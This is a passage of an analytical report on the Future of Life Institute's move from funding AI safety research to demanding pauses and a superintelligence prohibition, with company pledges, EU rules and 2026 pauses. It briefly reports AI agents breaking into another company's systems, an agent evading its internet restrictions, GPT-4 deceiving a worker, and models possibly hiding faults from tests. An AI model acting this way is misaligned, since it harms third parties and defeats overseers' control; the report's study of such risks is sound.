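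A research advance shortens the period of danger only if it brings forward the means of controlling a dangerous capability by more than it brings forward the capability itself. Suppose, with invented dates, that the capability will arrive in 2035 and the means of control in 2040, which leaves five years of danger. If a research project brings the means of control forward by three years and the capability by one, the danger lasts from 2034 to 2037, two years less than before. If the same project brings the capability forward by four years instead, the danger lasts from 2031 to 2037, a year longer than it would have without the project, even though the funders regarded it as safety research.

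Nobody can measure these effects beforehand, and researchers have an interest in believing that their own work mostly helps safety. A funder can therefore favor work with little commercial use, such as tests for dangerous abilities, although developers also learn from these tests what their systems can do. Where the two effects cannot be separated, speeding up protection is not enough, and someone also has to slow the dangerous capability down. That requires rivals to consent or face a penalty they cannot escape.

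## From asking for research to asking for a halt, 2015 to 2025

For several years the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not want anyone to slow AI down. It argued in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the best way to win the race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". In practice this meant paying for safety research. The text is undated, but it cites the poll from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and includes *Life 3.0* in its reading list, so FLI was probably still revising it in the second half of 2017. It was still online at the end of August 2026, more than three years after FLI first asked developers to stop.

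Weapons were an early exception to FLI's focus on research. In July 2015, the month it announced its first grants, FLI published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. FLI says that in 2017 it mobilised 3,700 scientists in 100 countries to support the United Nations treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. That November it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, which it says has had more than 100 million views. More than 5,000 people and organisations have signed its 2018 pledge that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine".

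FLI could campaign against these weapons without giving up its general position, because it objected to one use of AI, not to making AI more capable. A researcher who worked on image recognition could sign the pledge and continue that work. Even this narrow request has made slow progress. In September 2026, at a forum in New York that FLI co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty.

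### Rules for systems that did not exist yet

In 2020 the European Commission was planning a law on AI and asked for comments. That June, more than 120 people, including Russell and the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020). They expected companies to press for weaker rules and hoped the Commission would stand firm. They admitted that nobody could forecast the pace of AI progress, but thought it "easy to predict that it will occur". Because laws often stay in force longer than intended, they wanted rules that would also suit more capable and more general systems. The institute's *Additional Comments on European Commission White Paper on AI* (2020) recommended, for example, periodic safety reassessments of systems that keep learning.

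The signatories also rejected determinism, at least in part. They took technical progress for granted but treated AI's place in society as open. They wrote that electricity "just works the way it works", whereas early policy choices had largely shaped the internet and its economy, and they thought AI was more like the internet.

In *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020), ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, accused the letter's signatories of posing as friends of AI with legitimate concerns instead of opposing it openly, a tactic it described as common among alarmists. But nothing in the letter would have stopped any research, and a large share of its signatories built AI systems for a living. FLI did ask for a halt three years later, but that does not prove ITIF right about the 2020 letter.

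### Six months

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Developers produce a model by training it on huge amounts of data, which takes thousands of specialised chips for the largest models. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Here, a pause means a short stop, and a moratorium means a long one that ends only when stated conditions are met.

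Companies could have gone on selling their existing systems, and most AI research would not have been affected. The laboratories were to spend the six months working with outside experts on shared safety protocols, strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. In 2015 it had asked people to accept only that the risk was not negligible, but now it wanted developers to show that the risk was manageable before they went any further.

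Russell had helped to write FLI's first open letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), and FLI's staff consulted him and Bengio on this one. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged that the reforms FLI wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". FLI mainly hoped that companies would stop racing for long enough to agree on how to proceed more safely.

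FLI also had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure, with a threshold that nobody could exceed. An inspector could apply such a rule before training began, without guessing what the finished system could do. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, and the threshold would have needed regular revision because better training methods let developers get a more capable system from the same amount of computation.

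As a precedent, FLI cited the biologists who stopped some of their experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference. Both requests were temporary and affected only a few laboratories. However, the biologists had no products to sell or investors to satisfy, while the AI laboratories were competing for customers, and FLI could not penalise a laboratory that carried on.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *FLI open letter*, a post on LessWrong, warned that submitting a false name was too easy, and FLI confirmed that people had maliciously added some names before publication. The counter on FLI's website showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026.

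### Why experts signed

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) asked early signatories for their reasons for signing. The two MIT students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The study was coursework without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people they approached did not take part. They also reported more than 50,000 signatures, far more than FLI's own count.

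Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one signatory admitted not having read the whole letter. A few shared FLI's concern about human extinction, but many were more worried about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies.

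They signed mainly to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, believed the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, came closest to FLI's founding argument. Engineers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but he thought that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot".

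The participants also disagreed widely about what should happen next. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Perilli wanted OpenAI to let outsiders examine its data and methods, but not to stop its work. All of them thought that AI was moving too fast and could not be left to the market alone. The signatures are therefore good evidence that experts were uneasy, though only weak evidence that they supported the halt. FLI acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it completely.

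### Fifteen years

Two months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) complained in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". It still wanted a pause, but now focused on describing laws. FLI said governments should audit developers before large training runs and license the most powerful systems much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, requiring developers to prove that a system is suitable for release. It also proposed international agreements and an agency to enforce them.

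On 27 May 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a position calling for two halts. One was a pause on training new frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, until adequate oversight and regulation were in place. The other was a moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years. Even after that, FLI said, nobody should build superintelligence without safety guarantees in proportion to the risk, the aim of widespread benefit, and "a meaningful participatory process of global deliberation and consent". FLI did not explain in its position why it chose 15 years.

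### Thirty words

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that FLI released a statement signed by scientists and public figures on 22 October 2025. Its single 30-word sentence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement left out the earlier minimum of 15 years and the earlier pause on frontier AI.

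*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and an adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. FLI's own totals differ, with the website of the *Statement on Superintelligence* showing 71,390 signatures in July 2026 and FLI's list of open letters showing 134,015 the following month.

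Signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Both readings fit the sentence, because the prohibition would end when scientists agree it is safe to proceed, which could take years or centuries.

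| Date | What FLI wanted | From whom | For how long | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015–2017 | More safety research, without slowing AI | Funders and researchers | No fixed term | No end condition |
| June 2020 | Rules that allow for more capable AI | European Commission | No fixed term | No end condition |
| March 2023 | A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refused | At least 6 months | No firm condition, though laboratories were to write safety protocols meanwhile |
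| May 2024 | A pause on frontier AI training | Governments, by implication | No fixed term | Adequate oversight, safety measures and regulation |
| May 2024 | A moratorium on superintelligence | Governments, by implication | At least 15 years | Safety guarantees, widespread benefit and global consent |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Governments, by implication | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |

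The 2025 wording is easier to support than the 2023 wording but harder to enforce. In 2023 FLI could point to the computation used in training, which is measurable. Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, which developers may not know until they have built it. FLI also gave more than one definition. Hardin's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's website refers to "essentially all" of them. A system that beat everyone at 60 per cent of tasks would meet only the first definition. Any law based on the statement would need a stand-in measure that inspectors could check, and computing power is still the obvious candidate.

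### What had changed

Under the insurance calculation, justifying a halt takes a much greater danger than justifying research does, or a stronger reason to think that less drastic measures will fail. FLI's explanations since 2023 point to changes in the time available, the chance of disaster and its trust in developers.

Estimates of how much time was left changed most. At the 2015 conference, the researchers' median guess was that human-level AI was 30 years away. In 2023 FLI said it now assumed AGI would come "sooner than many expected", and by 2025, according to Hardin, leading experts believed that superintelligence was less than ten years off. Hardin's account makes the experts sound more united than they are. FLI's own introduction had listed confidence about the date as a myth because "the world's leading experts disagree".

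Having less time before advanced AI arrives can justify a halt even if nothing else changes. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research needs 20 years of work. In 2015, with 30 years left, researchers had ten to spare. If they had completed only five years of that work by 2025 and had ten years left, they would finish five years late. A 15-year moratorium would more than cover the shortfall, while a six-month pause would cover a tenth of it. But if they had completed ten years of the work by 2025, they would finish just in time without a halt. The case for a halt therefore depends partly on how far the research FLI had asked for had progressed.

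FLI also came to trust developers less. DeepMind's founders had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. In 2023 FLI wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but it still believed the companies wanted to pause and felt unable to. A year later it called their pace reckless and said they reportedly often treated safety as an afterthought. It also objected to "responsible scaling", under which a company promises to stop if its own tests reveal certain dangers. In FLI's view, this left the company to decide whether to stop when the danger was already present and its rivals were still going. Tegmark had recognised the problem of incentives in 2016 and hoped research could help solve it, but by 2024 FLI thought only regulation could.

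FLI offered less evidence that the technology was more dangerous than it had previously thought. In 2024 it said that superintelligence was "likely" to be uncontrollable, a stronger claim than before. It cited researchers who showed in 2022 that a model for finding medicines could design chemical weapons, and a test in which GPT-4 deceived a worker on an odd-jobs website into solving a puzzle meant to keep computers out. These cases made misuse and deception easier to imagine, but they do not show how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. FLI could still reasonably have raised its estimate without new evidence about the machines, because a disaster becomes more probable if researchers have less time and developers are less likely to use what they find.

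### MIRI makes the same turn

MIRI, which had once set out to build a superintelligence, reached a similar position around the same time. In 2023 it made policy its first objective and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the institute wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By 2026 it was calling for an end to the training of new general-purpose systems.

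MIRI (2024) called for a halt partly because alignment research, its own field, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without an international effort to suspend frontier research. In terms of the illustration above, MIRI thought researchers had done hardly any of the 20 years' work. It also put the chance of disaster so high that a halt would be worthwhile despite almost any drawback. FLI has not committed to such an estimate, and its case relies more on how companies behave.

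MIRI also had a more hopeful reason. Policymakers were discussing extinction from AI much more, and better, than before, which made government action seem more likely. This probably mattered to FLI too, although its argument did not rely on it. In 2015, a request to stop training AI would have sounded absurd to most politicians, because few of them had used a system capable enough to justify one.

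The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would allow developers to keep improving general-purpose systems as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, while MIRI would stop them earlier. MIRI's position is safer if nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, but it means giving up systems that might have been useful and harmless.

### Objections to a halt

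The oldest objection is that a halt favours the least careful developer, because developers who obey it fall behind those who do not. FLI replied in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they may be unable to control. The first point was reasonable but does not apply to a longer halt. Suppose a careful developer is a year ahead of a careless one. If only the careful one pauses for six months, its lead falls to six months. After a 15-year moratorium, it could be 14 years behind. The careless developer might also slow down if it had been copying the leader, though probably not for 15 years. FLI's second point will persuade only developers who already think they might lose control.

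For a longer halt, FLI would rely on treaties. In 2023 it pointed to the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as proof that rivals can cooperate. Inspections back the nuclear treaty, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological one, which makes it a poor model for a halt in which one cheat might be enough to cause the disaster.

Another objection is that unused computing power could build up during a halt, which researchers call a compute overhang. If developers stop training larger models but manufacturers keep making better chips, developers could make a sudden leap when the halt ends instead of a series of smaller steps. People would then have less chance to notice problems early. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, it would grow by about 40 per cent in six months and more than 32,000-fold in 15 years. Actual growth would probably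 be slower, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models. Tracking large concentrations of computing power, as FLI proposed, would show how much was building up but would not prevent the leap.

One contributor to the EA Forum's *Debate series* on whether to push for a pause suggested ending a pause gradually, by letting selected laboratories exceed a limit on computing power if they met strict safety requirements and tests showed that their earlier models behaved well. Regulators could then raise the limit one step at a time. This would work less well for systems capable of hiding their faults from tests.

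People who expect great benefits from AI also object to waiting for them. FLI replies, much as Aguirre does in his case for tools, that most of the benefits do not require superintelligence, and that existing systems could already do much more if companies adapted them to particular problems. This answer is more convincing for the 2025 statement than for the 2024 position, which would also have stopped work on better general-purpose systems. It may also be wrong. Suppose that superintelligence would cure cancer at once, and that nothing less would. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year, so a 15-year delay would mean about 150 million deaths. A risk of just under 2 per cent that everyone alive will die has the same expected death toll. Someone who made this extreme assumption about cancer would therefore still favour the moratorium if it removed a larger risk than that, even without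 counting future generations.

The last objection is that the halt might never end. FLI has not said what share of scientists would make a "broad" consensus. Under the 90 per cent rule it used for the Asilomar AI Principles, slightly more than a tenth of scientists could keep the prohibition in force indefinitely. The "provable" guarantees that FLI wanted in 2024 are also difficult because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial", a problem familiar from its first research agenda. Developers might be able to prove something narrower, such as that a system cannot run without authorisation.

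Russell replied to such objections by asking whether it was really too much to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. FLI's comparison with medicines leads to the same answer. A company that can never show its drug is safe never gets to sell it, and few people consider that a fault in the rules. But a company can test a drug on a few volunteers first. If developing superintelligence is prohibited, there is nothing to test, so scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory and the behaviour of weaker systems.

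Some past halts were temporary, and one has lasted. The biologists resumed most of their experiments within a year, and the United States lifted a 2014 pause on funding research that makes certain viruses more dangerous after about three years. In both cases, those in charge had a fairly narrow question to answer and wrote rules for later work. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on testing broke down in 1961. In 1963, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere with no end date, and it is still in force.

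## What companies and governments did in response, 2023 to 2026

FLI's first call for a halt was a letter asking for a six-month pause. The six months ended on 22 September 2023 without any laboratory announcing one. MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) said, "Well, that didn't happen, obviously." Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun, because OpenAI kept improving its models while Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

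The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Laboratories could stop or continue without telling anyone, and no outsider could inspect OpenAI or Google to check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and began releasing it in December. So Google probably did not comply with FLI's request, and OpenAI may have held off for its own reasons.

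Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were caught in a "race to the bottom". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, since the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cites a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, congressional hearings and emergency meetings at the White House as evidence of progress. But ChatGPT had come out less than four months before the letter and would have worried politicians without it.

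In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set before any known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months ran out, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Other companies made similar promises at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

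### The European Union writes a law

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law sorted systems by their use, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer could have escaped most of the law's duties. The Future of Life Institute recommended widening the law to cover these models, and now claims a "successful push" to include them.

FLI deserves some of the credit because it was making this argument in 2021, before most politicians had heard of such models. But ChatGPT did more than any lobbying to show why the models mattered, and many other groups wanted the same change. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the two sides agreed on a text that December.

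Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to do four things since August 2025:

- keep technical documentation
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for obeying copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn from the European market.

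The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the Act's threshold is close to the limit FLI proposed in 2023. FLI wanted developers to stop there, whereas the Act lets them continue with extra duties. The Act also largely excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market, and several of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. FLI has continued to work on the details, and in April 2026 it commented on draft rules for how the Commission will evaluate models and punish breaches.

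### Grading the companies

FLI also began to publish report cards on AI developers. It released the first AI Safety Index in December 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test a model before release |
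| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable thresholds trigger a response |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible plan for controlling AGI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company reports serious incidents |

FLI's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They judged against fixed standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. On the American grading scale FLI uses, A+ is worth 4.3, A is 4.0 and F is 0.

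Anthropic got the highest grade in 2024, a C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The other five companies got D+ or lower. The table shows the later grades, which come from the 2026 edition and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
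|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades exaggerate small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points in 2026. The results for existential safety are clearer. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported poor grades there in the December 2025 edition. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six companies failed.

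Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the latest survey, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published their answers in full. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply, though xAI had answered before. A company that discloses little can get a poor grade even if its private practices are good, and FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

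FLI is also campaigning to restrict the companies it grades. It selects the indicators, the evidence and the experts, one of whom, Stuart Russell, helped write its first open letter and received one of its first grants. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed FLI's statement on superintelligence. If all ten indicators in that domain counted equally, moving from an F to an A+ on this one would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That could have raised OpenAI back to a C+, but it is much smaller than the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral. The index is therefore more useful for comparing companies with very different practices than for judging whether one company has improved by half a grade.

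### The promises weaken

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. FLI had warned that competition would put pressure on a voluntary promise to stop, and the new policy made an exception for that situation.

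The 2026 index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic, as companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But each wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None of them defined what would start or end a pause, or who would judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites an earlier criticism that Anthropic would never have to keep its pledge, because at least one of the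 other companies would never stop.

The condition is more defensible than this suggests, because a company that stops alone may lose ground without making anyone safer. But someone has to negotiate an agreement that covers everyone, and the companies waiting for each other had not done so. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, said that requiring developers to disclose their safety practices was no longer enough and that governments needed to do more.

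### Which pauses came before the harm?

That month, according to the index, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's new model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The orders used export controls, which are designed to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals. Anthropic had released a later version, Fable 5.2, by November.

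In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google over the next two months. Several pauses followed. OpenAI describes its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause followed another incident, in which an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

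| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Wider release of its Mythos model | Concern about what the model could do | Planned |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The July break-in | Reactive |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Break-ins by its own models | Reactive |
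| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and some uses of its most capable models | An agent that evaded restrictions | Reactive |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Preventive, after a warning |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | Planned |

The reactive pauses were still useful because the companies stopped after fairly small harms and before larger ones. Nicholas Agar had predicted that clumsy machines would give people second chances, as they did here. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what FLI had in mind, because tests revealed the problem before customers had the model.

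Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long first stage of training, is the clearest example of a planned pause in training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that "we undertook it proactively". But the summer's incidents had already persuaded Amodei that the industry should slow down, so the delay was not entirely independent of them.

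Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when to resume. In its October share prospectus, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, while continuing to release products. The writer still believes that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points to other sacrifices Anthropic made, such as moving many researchers from capabilities work to safety.

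### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei linked to it in September and used the same phrase for his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the July break-in had shown a group of agents pursuing a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable but equally misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

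He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would also help answer the complaint that nobody can check Anthropic's pauses.

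Amodei thought that FLI's 2023 request had "made little sense back then" because laboratories would have had little to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so he compared studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thought researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models.

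He has a point about technical research, but FLI also wanted to use the six months to develop safety rules and outside oversight, which did not require more capable models. The disagreement is a clear example of David Collingridge's dilemma. In 2023 there was less evidence to study, but stopping would have cost less. By November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares in what KTVU calls the largest public offering on record, the evidence was better, but far more money depended on continued progress.

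On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It called for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not require any company to slow its AI development.

When world leaders called for restraint at the United Nations that month, FLI's Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but said the situation needed practical solutions. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to a joint statement from heads of state by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. This demand was narrower than FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence, and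 a company could act on it at once.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) asked for a legal limit of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, with an exception for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The longer wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

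Suppose each model takes 90 days to build, and the developer does no work on the next one during the waiting period. With no waiting period, a developer could build about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to three and a half, and a 90-day wait to two. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that society "must make deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed people, and proof of adequate safeguards at each new level of capability. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that left humanity without control of its future. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia*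 (2026) reports their view that laboratories should not decide alone how far AI may go.

To set the levels, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N words that actually appear the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

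A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A regulator could compare models this way only if everyone used the same text and divided it into words in the same way. Two models that predict text equally well can also differ in what they can do, for example because one was trained more on using tools. OpenAI's call for other tests is therefore essential to the proposal.

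### The case for carrying on

President Trump rejects a slowdown. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. His administration had argued in its 2025 AI Action Plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages, so a country that holds back leaves these to its rivals. Amodei shares part of this view. He considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he does not want to lose its benefits.

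Like the similar objection to FLI's proposals, this argument is much stronger against a long halt than a short one. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week halt would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The argument also doesn't apply to an agreement that China keeps. The Trump administration has arranged a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, though this is far less than an agreement to slow down.

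Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If companies already hold back unsafe products, a common limit would also delay the safe ones. Meta's delay supports his argument, but the argument is less convincing because Meta was among the companies that weakened their promises to pause.

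Others distrust the people who would write the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, wrote that Amodei's plan had a single point of failure, the regulator. He also expected large laboratories to shape the rules and shut out newcomers. A waiting period that applied only to frontier models would spare most small companies, but it would give officials considerable power over the few companies it covered.

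Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and thinks Anthropic encourages others to race by trying to stay in front. In an interview reported by Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»*, Tegmark accused Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of breaking earlier promises. He thought their leaders understood the danger but did not trust each other enough to stop, and needed the rest of the world to step in.

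### Deliberate choices, or something less

These decisions meet the four conditions for a deliberate choice to very different degrees.

| Decision | Options described in time | Evidence weighed | Entitled decider | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly | Yes, in public | Yes, for the EU | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| US suspension of Fable 5 | Only after release | Unclear | Yes, under export law | Yes |
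| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Only after incidents | Yes, mainly inside the company | For its own models | Only by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | Yes | Yes, mainly inside the company | For its own model | Only by Anthropic |
| White House accord | Partly | Unclear | Disputed, since no legislature voted on it | No |

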